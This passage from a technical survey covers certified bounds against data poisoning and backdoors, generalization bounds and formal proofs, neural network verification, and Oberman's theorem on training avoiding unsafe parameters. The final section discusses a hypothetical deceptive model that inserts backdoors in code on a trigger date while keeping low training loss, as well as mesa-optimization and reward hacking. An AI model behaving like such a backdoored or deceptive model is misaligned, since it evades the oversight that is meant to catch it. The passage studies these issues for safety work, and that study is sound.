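At the second step, the program's bounds on θ are 0.95 and 1.05. The gradient θ − a therefore lies between 0.95 − 2.1 = −1.15 and 1.05 − 1.9 = −0.85. Subtracting half of this interval from the interval for θ gives 1.375 to 1.625. The lower end combines θ = 0.95 with a gradient of −0.85, but the gradient can be −0.85 only if θ = 1.05.

As with x − 0.5x in the first section, the problem is that the old θ occurs twice, once on its own and once inside the gradient. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *MIBP-Cert* that the widths of the two terms therefore add up, so the box can only grow, even when training pulls the parameters together. The true widths would still be 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 if someone could alter the labels afresh before each step, so reusing the same labels doesn't cause the problem.

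In this example, each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5 and adds 0.1. After 20 steps the width is about 665, while the true width is still below 0.2. Smaller steps do not solve the problem. With a step size of 0.05, the interval is 0.66 wide after the 30 steps needed to reach the same total step size as before.

A wide interval is still correct, but it may not be useful. For example, the interval in the last row doesn't confirm that θ ends above 1.6, even though the true range lies entirely above 1.6.

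### Exact programs

Sosnin and colleagues also write the whole training run as one optimization problem. The unknowns are the altered data, the parameters after each step, and yes-or-no variables for choices such as whether a ReLU neuron is active. The constraints describe the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. A solver then finds the smallest and largest final values of each parameter. The problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which can take exponentially long to solve.

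The comparison used 128 points from the half-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents. The model was a 10-parameter linear classifier whose inputs were powers and products of the coordinates. It trained for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label.

| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 |
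| Exact program for each step, with a box in between | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact program for the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 |

To check the exact result, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the model with each of the 128 possible flips. For every parameter, some flip reached the lower limit and another reached the upper limit. Retraining alone would have answered the question in a problem this small, but the solver becomes useful when there are too many altered datasets to try.

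Most of the improvement in the table comes from following the steps together. A box keeps only the limits on each parameter, so it omits how the parameters depend on one another and which label the attacker flipped.

A loss with two parameters shows how much this can loosen the bounds. For 0.2x² + 0.7xy + 0.8y² and step size 1, gradient descent replaces x with 0.6x − 0.7y and y with −0.7x − 0.6y. Two such steps multiply both parameters by 0.85, so if x and y each start in an interval of width 1, their true ranges after two steps have width 0.85. But after one step the ranges have width 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. If we draw a box around them and apply the second step to the whole box, the widths grow to 1.69, even though each calculation is exact for the box it starts from.

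MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz and colleagues introduced after FullCert, works this way, with an exact program for each step and a box between steps. On the example with labels 1 and 3, it gives the true widths, because a box loses nothing when there is only one parameter. Lorenz and colleagues used it to certify an accuracy of 81.4 per cent on a half-moons dataset whose inputs could shift by up to 0.01, compared with 71.5 per cent for FullCert and 69.0 per cent for an early version of Abstract Gradient Training. With shifts of up to 0.0001, all three methods certified between 83 and 84 per cent.

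Exact steps can also handle changes that are hard to describe with intervals. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 adults over 50 and treated every missing answer as unknown. They proved that for 95.8 per cent of the test cases, the prediction would be the same whatever the missing answers were. The model was right only 56.3 per cent of the time, so these guarantees applied to a rather poor model.

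Several developers of Abstract Gradient Training have built a successor that also includes the test predictions in the exact program. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first method for whole training runs that is both sound and complete, where "complete" means that it confirms every true guarantee if given enough time. While the solver runs, it keeps track of the most damaging attack it has found and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The answer is exact when the damage from that attack equals the limit.

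All models in the experiments were linear. With 100 half-moon points, the solver found an exact answer within an hour only if the attacker could flip at most five labels. For six or more, it still gave a valid limit. The older methods certified an accuracy of 0 per cent in every experiment, partly because the datasets were so small that each altered example had a large effect.

### Larger models

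Experiments with larger models used interval arithmetic. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use, making a single pass through about two million records. With batches of 10,000 records, the bounds on the prediction error were still informative when an attacker could slightly alter every record.

The second case was MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an attacker who could flip labels. Sosnin and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained a linear classifier for three steps, each using all the images. They compared the result with DPA, a method Levine and Feizi published in 2020. DPA splits the data into 3,000 parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among them. Because each label belongs to only one part, flipping it can change at most one vote. If 2,000 models vote for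 7 and 800 for 1, an attacker would have to flip at least 600 labels to prevent 7 from winning.

DPA gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every test, but it took about 20 hours and the memory for 3,000 models. Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. DPA's guarantee covers the models' combined vote, so it doesn't help someone who wants to deploy a single model trained in the usual way.

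For the medical case, Sosnin and colleagues took a small network that recognizes abnormal retinal scans but had not been trained on scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They then trained only its final dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, could be wrong. Beyond that point, the additional training was no longer guaranteed to have helped. If an attacker could instead change pixel values by more than 0.02, altering about 500 scans was enough to lose this guarantee.

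Guarantees against backdoors were much weaker. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the image given to the finished model. Even with clean training data, pixel changes of 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50 per cent.

The driving case used a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. After training it on five videos, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only its dense layers on another video with difficult lighting. They allowed for some labels in that video being wrong by a limited amount. The bounds on the error widened as the number of suspect labels grew, and they were very sensitive to how wrong each label could be.

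In both cases the guarantee treats the earlier layers as fixed and covers only the data from the last stage of training. If somebody had tampered with the data used to train those layers, the reachable set would not include the result.

### What makes the bounds grow

The interval method doesn't work for large models because its boxes become too wide to prove anything. Time isn't the obstacle, since the method usually adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, according to Sosnin and colleagues.

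A wide layer adds up many uncertain numbers, and a sound method has to allow for all the errors pointing in the same direction. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs that are each uncertain by 0.001, its output is uncertain by 1. In a deep network, each layer multiplies the uncertainty it receives. If each of ten layers multiplies a number by between 0.9 and 1.1, the result can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times the starting value.

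The usual loss for problems with many classes widens the bounds further. It turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each probability separately. With ten classes and scores between −1 and 1, the upper limit for each class is 0.45, so the limits add up to 4.5. Sosnin and colleagues got tighter guarantees for regression and two-class problems, and they compressed the MNIST images because of this problem.

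More passes through the data mean more training steps, and the box can grow at each one. Large batches help because n altered examples then make up a smaller share of the average. To get useful guarantees, Sosnin and colleagues often had to use large batches or train for only a few passes. Training a language model from scratch requires many wide layers, a very large number of steps and a choice among tens of thousands of possible next words, all of which widen the box.

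### Deleted records, privacy and new data

A company that has to delete somebody's records may have to retrain every model that used them. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the company can postpone retraining if a box for up to n removals shows that a prediction would be the same afterward. It can then keep giving that prediction until it has received n deletion requests. Of the changes they compared on a half-moons dataset of 3,000 points, removal gave the tightest bounds, because the program has to consider only gradients from examples it already has. The certificate applies to the prediction and does not show that the parameters are free of the deleted records.

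Boxes can also reduce the noise that a private system has to add to its answers. Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal about any one person's data, and the necessary noise depends on how much one record could change the answer. If replacing many records would not change a classifier's answer, much less noise is enough. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this idea from classification to numerical predictions and to training itself. With strict privacy settings, its training method outperformed the standard private version of SGD at the same batch size and step size, but it works for fewer kinds of model.

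*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses reachable sets to bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. By a classical result, this gap is small on average if replacing one training example hardly changes the model's loss. Earlier bounds derived the size of that change from assumptions such as smoothness, whereas the paper computes it from a box-shaped reachable set.

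A box for one dataset does not show how the algorithm would behave on others, so the method also computes a box that allows for replacing all the data. It can add boxes for intermediate numbers of replacements. Datasets that differ from the original in more examples get less weight. With the default weights and 95 per cent confidence, the correction for unseen datasets multiplies the bound by about 3.9. The result limits the average gap over all possible training sets, so the gap for one particular model could be larger.

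The largest experiments trained a hate speech classifier on the outputs of language models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights stayed fixed. The bounds were much tighter than earlier sound bounds but, like them, became looser with network depth and training time.

### The programs behind the bounds

The theorems behind these enclosures were proved on paper and concern exact real numbers. The programs that compute the enclosures use floating-point arithmetic, and no proof assistant has checked them. If a program rounds an upper limit down, even slightly, the enclosure can exclude a value that training could reach. Interval software can prevent this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The training run also rounds its numbers, so its parameters may lie just outside a very tight enclosure.

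The exact results also depend on Gurobi, a commercial solver that works with rounded numbers and allows small violations of the constraints. Guo and Ang's program for convergence proofs converted a solver's decimals into exact fractions that Lean could check, but the exact methods for training runs have no such step. Anyone can confirm an attack that Gurobi finds by retraining on the altered data, but there is no similar test for the conclusion that no worse attack exists, which relies on the solver having correctly ruled out all the others.

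## What can be proved about the trained model?

A guarantee about a trained model can bound its average loss on new data, or it can establish a property for every input in a specified set. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. For example, a classifier can be right on 99.9 per cent of new images and still change its answer when someone slightly alters one of them.

### Fresh test examples

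The simplest guarantee about new data is the test bound from the first section, which has a short proof. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and we measure it on n fresh examples drawn independently from the source of future inputs. Let p be the true average loss and p̂ the measured average. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) · E[e^(s(p̂ − p))].

The examples are independent, so the average on the right is a product of n factors, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to e^(s²/(8n²)), because the loss varies within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−st + s²/(8n)), which is smallest at s = 4nt, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same argument works in the other direction, so

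P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For 10,000 examples, the right-hand side falls to 1 per cent at t = 0.016, so the measured average is within 0.016 of the true average with 99 per cent confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for a linear classifier and a large language model.

The proof requires the parameters to be fixed before anyone draws the test examples. Training examples can't serve as test examples because the parameters depend on them. A model that memorizes its training examples and guesses on everything else has zero training loss, whatever its true loss.

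### Bounds from the training data

A bound computed from the training data has to allow for every model that training might have chosen. If there are N candidates, the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most N times as large, and the error at 99 per cent confidence becomes

t = √(ln(200N)/(2n)).

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is only 0.025. But a network with k parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^(32k) possible settings. With 60,000 training examples, t passes 1 at about 5,400 parameters. The bound is then true but useless, or "vacuous" as specialists call it, because the loss never exceeds 1.

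Counting also treats two nearly identical models as completely different. Rademacher complexity avoids this by measuring how well a class of models can match random noise. Let f(z) be a model's loss on example z, and give each training example z_k a random sign σ_k, either +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average, over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, of

max over f of |σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)|/n.

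If the class contains a single model, this average is at most 1/√n, because the signs mostly cancel. If the class contains a model for every possible pattern of 0 and 1 losses, then for each sign pattern some model has loss 1 exactly on the examples with the more common sign. The maximum is therefore always at least 1/2.

Write R for the average of this quantity over random training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true and training losses of every model in the class differ by at most

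2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where b is a limit on the size of the losses. The proof compares the training examples with an imaginary second sample from the same source. Swapping an example between the two samples doesn't change the probabilities, but it flips the sign of one term in the difference between their averages, which is how random signs enter. The second term in the bound covers the luck of the draw. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, so the gap is rarely far above its average.

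A wide enough network can fit any labels on its training examples, right or wrong. The class of all such networks therefore has an R of at least 1/2, and the bound is at least 1 even if the trained model does very well on new data.

Limiting the size of the weights can help. Suppose a linear model's weight vector has length at most W and its n training inputs each have length at most X. The model's best match to a sign pattern is W times the length of the signed average of the inputs, and that length is at most X/√n on average over random patterns. The complexity of the model's outputs is therefore at most WX/√n, regardless of the number of weights. For W = X = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01. However, standard extensions to deep networks multiply the sizes of the layers' weights together, and ten layers of size 3 give a factor of 59,049.

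### The formal proofs

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the Rademacher bound in Lean. Their library is FoML, the project that avoided conditional expectation. The theorem assumes independent examples and bounded losses. It also requires the largest gap to be measurable, a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit. With infinitely many models, the gap may not be measurable, and its probability is then undefined. Mathlib's results cover only countable classes, whose models can be listed one by one. Sonoda and colleagues extended the result to classes in which the loss changes continuously with the parameters, by showing that a countable set of parameter settings, such as those with rational entries, gives the same largest gap.

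The theorem covers many neural networks in principle, but anyone applying it still has to bound R for their network. The library provides such a bound for linear predictors.

Earlier formal work covered simpler classes. MLCert (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) contains a bound for neural networks but, as Sonoda and colleagues note, restricts the parameters to a finite set. Every model stored on a computer meets this restriction, but a bound based on counting the possible parameter settings becomes vacuous even for quite small networks.

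*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) proves in Lean that decision stumps are learnable. A decision stump classifies a number by comparing it with a threshold, for example labelling it "yes" up to the threshold and "no" above it. Suppose a learner uses the largest "yes" example as its threshold. The usual proof takes an interval of probability ε just below the true threshold. The learner's error can exceed ε only if all n examples miss this interval, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, 459 examples are enough.

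This argument has a gap, because an interval with probability exactly ε may not exist if some single values have positive probability. Tristan and colleagues report that formalizing the result revealed errors and many omitted details in several published accounts. Their method draws all random numbers in advance and treats the learning program as an ordinary function of them, much as Certigrad rewrites a random node as θ + ε.

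*AI4SLT* criticizes the bounds in FoML as loose because they control the gap for the whole class at once. It instead considers only models close to the best one. It measures the size of this smaller class by how many balls of each radius would cover it, so nearly identical models no longer count separately. This gives sharp error rates for linear regression, including a version that favours sparse weights. People planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them. The development has about 30,000 lines of Lean, with no gaps or added axioms, and took roughly 500 hours of supervised work.

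### Stability of SGD

The class of possible models matters less if no single example has much effect on the result of training. This classical result underlies the bounds from reachable sets. To prove it, suppose that replacing one training example changes the model's average loss on any given example by at most ε. A training example and a fresh one come from the same source, so exchanging them changes none of the probabilities. The average loss on a training example therefore equals the average loss on a fresh example after that example has replaced one in the training set. The replacement changes the loss by at most ε, so the average gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is also at most ε.

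Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that SGD is stable in this sense. Suppose the loss on every example is convex and L-smooth with gradients no longer than G, and no step size exceeds 2/L. Run SGD on two datasets of n examples that differ in one place, and let both runs draw the same positions at random. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses the same example in both runs. Such a step never moves the two sets of parameters farther apart, because the loss is convex and smooth. With probability 1/n, the step uses the differing examples and can add at most 2η_tG to the distance. The average distance after T steps is therefore at most (2G/n) · Ση_t. The loss changes by at most G times the distance, so SGD is stable with

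ε = (2G²/n) · Ση_t.

For 60,000 examples, G = 1 and a step size of 0.01, one pass of 60,000 steps gives ε = 2 · 600/60,000 = 0.02. Ten passes give 0.2, and fifty give 1, which is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. With a constant step size and a fixed number of passes, the number of examples cancels out, so more data doesn't improve the bound. The guarantee is an average over training sets and random draws, so a single run can have a larger gap.

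*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) turned this argument into a proof about a program. It introduced a logic for comparing two runs of the same code. Each statement in the logic has the form "if the runs' parameters are a distance d apart before this code, they are on average at most f(d) apart afterwards". For the line that draws a position, f(d) = d, since both runs draw the same position. For the update, f(d) = d + 2η_tG if the differing example is drawn and f(d) = d otherwise, and a rule of the logic averages the two cases to d + 2η_tG/n. Another rule applies this function once for each pass through the loop, which gives the total.

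Barthe and colleagues implemented the logic in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for programs that use randomness, and machine-checked their main examples, including SGD. The verified SGD program is a seven-line loop that works with real numbers and calls an exact gradient, so the theorem does not cover rounding or the code that computes gradients.

They also treat non-convex losses, for which a step on the same example can move the two runs further apart. The argument then relies on the runs staying identical until they draw the differing example. With 60,000 examples, the chance of drawing it in the first 6,000 steps is about 10 per cent. If the step size shrinks quickly enough, later steps can move the runs only slightly apart.

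### Every input in a region

To exclude failures in a whole region of inputs, a program can bound the network's output over that region. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

For x between −1 and 2, the output y is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂, and therefore −1 to 2 for y. Like the intervals for training, the bounds on y are loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x.

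CROWN, a method that many current tools build on, keeps this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. On this range, h₁ lies below the line 2(x + 1)/3, and h₂ lies above β(x − 1) for any slope β between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − β(x − 1).

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end of the range. It equals 2β at x = −1 and 2 − β at x = 2. Choosing β = 2/3 minimizes the larger of these values and gives an upper bound of 4/3. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −1/3. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically.

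If the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the range. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are inactive and y = 0. For x between 0 and 2, h₁ is exactly x, and the linear bounds give 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Straight lines | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| Straight lines after one split | 0 to 1 |

The straight lines are enough to prove that y stays below 1.5, which intervals can't do. Proving that y stays below 1.2 requires the split. In the worst case, each split doubles the number of cases, so verifying a network with thousands of undecided neurons can exceed any time limit.

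### The 2026 competition

An annual contest compares tools of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting on a GPU. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code.

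The problems included these networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Small changes to the chosen pixels do not change the predicted class |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | The vehicle in the image appears at about the requested distance |
| Components for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Errors stay within limits, or larger inputs give larger outputs |
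| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the predicted class |

The organizers set these questions, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it. The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a problem is. VGG-16 is the largest network in the contest, but some of its 18 problems vary only one pixel, and the image generators have only five varying inputs. The transformers, whose architecture is closest to that of language models, are tiny. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component because transformers are so hard to verify.

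A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network. A tool that reports the property as proved doesn't have to submit a proof, so a false report can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations and can report a property as proved when it finds none, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

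Even a counterexample can be disputed, because the tools and the organizers' software round differently. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another "correctly" refuted it. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof.

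### Checking a solver's answer

A certificate would let others check a claim that a property holds. In TorchLean, an outside solver can search for good bounds by any method and return them as a certificate. The certificate contains an interval for the input of each neuron, the straight lines and their slopes, and a record of which neurons the solver assumed to be active or inactive in each case. A checker written in Lean recomputes each step through the network and accepts the certificate only if the bounds follow and imply the property. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, George and colleagues confirmed that 318 of 360 test images keep the correct label under small changes. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

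On 30 problems in the competition's format, with a small digit-recognition network, TorchLean's interval bounds proved no properties and its linear bounds proved six. An external α-CROWN solver found sufficient bounds for 13, but these count as guarantees in TorchLean only after Lean has replayed them.

The checker in this experiment used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed, so an accepted certificate is weaker than a kernel-checked theorem. A rounding error could in principle change the result in a very close case. TorchLean also has interval arithmetic with proved rounding, which can avoid this problem but is slower.

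### Shorter proofs from understanding

The methods described so far use the network's architecture and weights, but no explanation of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation makes proofs easier. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers differed only in their random seed, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

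The inputs are drawn uniformly from all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, so the model's accuracy over them is a definite number that a proof can bound. Each proof combines a general theorem, which holds for any weights, with a calculation on one model's weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Attention determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. Examining the models showed that the attention on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever that number increases by 1. The largest number therefore usually dominates, and the model copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

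| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequence. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so one worst-case assumption covers all the much smaller numbers.

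The last row shows how much the method of bounding a sum can matter. Suppose a score is 10y − 9y, where y is 0 or 1. Bounding the terms separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 9 = −9, although the score is never negative. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one term to the other before they bound each term.

Some of the short proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with its strongest component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. In models where this component was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds. An explanation that fits the model better therefore gives a better guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes grading explanations by the bounds they make possible. It also credits later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

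For this task, a statistical test would give a higher lower bound on accuracy than the shorter proofs do. Testing a model of average accuracy on 10,000 random sequences would typically show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it is at least 98.3 per cent accurate. The proofs give certainty rather than 99 per cent confidence, but they require a precise description of the input distribution, which nobody has for ordinary text.

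Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the small errors not covered by an explanation. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices. Simplifying the product as a whole causes only a small error. Simplifying each factor separately would make the proof even shorter, but the error bound would then have to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. That makes the bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee worthless. In the real model the errors largely cancel, but they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

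## Can it be proved that training avoids dangerous behaviour?

Verification tools and compact proofs apply to models that have already been trained. For a potentially dangerous model, it would be better to know in advance that training is very unlikely to reach unsafe parameters, such as those of a model that hides backdoors in the code it writes. In *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, Oberman (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for an idealised form of training. The theorem takes the set of unsafe parameters as given, but for many kinds of dangerous behaviour, nobody can yet define that set.

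### Training with continuous noise

Oberman wrote the theorem for a safety argument by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They have proposed an AI that only makes predictions, with a separate guardrail that checks its outputs, and their argument requires a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

The model of training starts from a gradient step with a small step size h and adds Gaussian noise:

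x_{t+h} = x_t − h∇f(x_t) + σ√h · ξ.

Each entry of ξ is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. As h shrinks towards zero, the path becomes a continuous random motion called Langevin dynamics. One unit of time corresponds to 1/h steps.

The distribution of x_t settles into an equilibrium π, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−2f(x)/σ²). If σ² = 2 and the minimum loss is 0, the density at a point with loss 8 is about 3,000 times lower than at the minimum. In the earlier example of SGD on x²/2, a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1 correspond to σ² = 0.1, so the model gives an equilibrium variance of 0.05, close to the exact value of 0.053.

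Let A be the set of unsafe parameters and π(A) its probability at equilibrium. Oberman assumes that the loss is μ-strongly convex and proves that

P(x_t ∈ A) ≤ π(A) + √(χ₀² · π(A)) · e^(−μt).

The left side is the probability that the parameters are unsafe at time t. The number χ₀² measures how far the starting distribution is from equilibrium. It is the average, under π, of (r₀ − 1)², where r₀ is the starting density divided by the equilibrium density, so it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The second term shrinks as training goes on, and from time ln(χ₀²/π(A))/(2μ) onwards it is at most π(A). The probability that the parameters are unsafe is then at most 2π(A).

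The proof tracks r_t, the density at time t divided by the equilibrium density. At equilibrium r_t equals 1 everywhere, so the average of (r_t − 1)² under π measures the distance from equilibrium. Noise evens out differences in r_t between neighbouring points, so this average falls at a rate of σ² times the average squared slope of r_t. Strong convexity implies a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the average of (r_t − 1)² by σ²/(2μ) times the same average squared slope. The average of (r_t − 1)² therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

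The last step is to relate this average to the set A. The function 1_A equals 1 inside A and 0 outside. The excess probability P(x_t ∈ A) − π(A) is the average under π of the product (r_t − 1)(1_A − π(A)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The first is at most √χ₀² · e^(−μt) and the second is at most √π(A), which gives the bound.

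The theorem concerns a single moment, such as the end of a run of fixed length, and does not bound the probability that training ever passes through A. In a long enough run, the noise will almost surely carry the parameters into any set with positive equilibrium probability.

### Crossing the unsafe set

Even if A is very unlikely at equilibrium, it can be very likely earlier in the run. Oberman shows this with the loss x²/2 and σ² = 2, for which the equilibrium is the standard Gaussian. The run starts at x = 10, and the unsafe set is the interval from 4 to 6. At time t, x is Gaussian with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t).

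| Time | Mean of x | Probability of being between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.007% |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0.003% |

At time log 2, the probability is about 24,000 times its equilibrium value. Every run must cross the interval to get from 10 to 0. The unsafe parameters have a lower loss than the starting point but a higher loss than the minimum, so gradient descent moves towards them.

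If the process starts at exactly 10, χ₀² is infinite and the bound is useless. If the starting point is instead drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, χ₀² is about e^100. The bound then exceeds 1 until about time 45, and it guarantees a probability of at most 2π(A) only from time 55. The true probability falls to that level at about time 4.1. With steps of size 0.01, that takes about 410 steps, while the bound guarantees it only after about 5,500.

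A condition on the start can rule out the temporary rise. Suppose the starting density is nowhere more than M times the equilibrium density. The value of r_t at any point is an average of starting values of the ratio, so it can never exceed M. Therefore

P(x_t ∈ A) ≤ M · π(A)

at every time t. If the start is uniform between −2 and 2, for example, M is about 4.6, and the probability of being between 4 and 6 never exceeds 0.015 per cent. But M can be enormous for a model with many parameters. If the starting distribution is half as wide as the equilibrium in each of 100 directions, M is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The cap is then useful only if π(A) is much smaller than 10⁻³⁰.

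Oberman also studies how the shape of A affects the rate of approach to equilibrium. Some sets are isolated, meaning that their probability approaches its equilibrium value faster than the rate μ. When the loss is quadratic and curves equally in all directions, the drift of the mean is the slowest part of the approach to equilibrium. If A is symmetric about the minimum, a small shift of the mean adds as much probability on one side as it removes on the other. The rate in the bound is then at least 2μ, and the waiting time roughly halves.

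Isolation alone does not prevent the temporary rise. Adding the mirror image, from −6 to −4, to the unsafe set in the example makes the set symmetric and doubles the rate, but a run from 10 still has a 75 per cent chance of being inside the set at time log 2. A limit that holds at all times also requires a finite M. One of Oberman's examples of an isolated set is a ball around the minimum, which can't be an unsafe set here because the theory assumes the minimum is safe.

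### How much the assumptions leave out

Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. Oberman uses strong convexity as a model of fine-tuning or late training, when the parameters stay in one valley. The theorem also holds for some non-convex losses, with a smaller rate in place of μ. For a strongly convex loss with an added bump of height b, a standard result guarantees a rate of at least μe^(−2b/σ²). With b = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this guaranteed rate is about 485 million times smaller than μ, and the waiting time grows by the same factor.

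The noise in the model is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise in SGD depends on the data. If the noise along x in the example had twice the assumed standard deviation, the equilibrium probability of the unsafe interval would rise from 0.003 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Oberman does not address this difference, and the theorem does not cover Adam.

Continuous time is also an idealisation. Oberman extends the main bound to small discrete steps with added Gaussian noise, but the extended bound includes a small extra error. The cap M · π(A) does not carry over to this algorithm. The step size must be at most of the order of 1/L, and training at the edge of stability depends on steps too large to be described by a continuous path.

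Even if all this held, someone would have to show that π(A) is small. Oberman proves that it shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters if the noise is strong enough and the volume of the unsafe set at each loss level does not grow too quickly. According to the paper, this result covers unsafe sets that depend on only a few parameters, but that is not generally true. For example, with the loss ‖x‖²/2 and σ² = 2, the first parameter has a 0.003 per cent chance of exceeding 4, whether the model has one parameter or a billion. A second bound, for weak noise, depends on the gap in loss between the unsafe parameters and the minimum. For a gap of 0.1 and a billion parameters, it requires σ² to be below 0.0000000004, even if the loss curves equally in all directions.

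This gap in loss is the most important assumption for safety. Oberman requires every unsafe model to have a loss at least some fixed amount above the minimum, so that the danger shows up in the training loss. But a model might write good code except when a prompt mentions a certain date, and then add a backdoor. If the date never appears in the training data, this model can have the same training loss as an honest one. Oberman writes that a deceptive model with low loss violates the assumption "by definition" and leaves such models to the guardrail.

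A real network can have many different parameter settings with nearly the same low loss, and the loss alone doesn't show which of them are safe. Assuming strong convexity hides this problem, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimizer, and every model far from it, including any deceptive one, has a noticeably higher loss.

Oberman also notes that the dynamics depend only on the loss and the noise, and concludes that this rules out mesa-optimization and reward hacking. It does rule out a training process that optimizes a hidden objective. But mesa-optimization usually means that the trained model has its own objective, and such a model may have a low loss. Reward hacking often happens because the official objective rewards the wrong behaviour, and optimizing that objective more faithfully doesn't prevent this.

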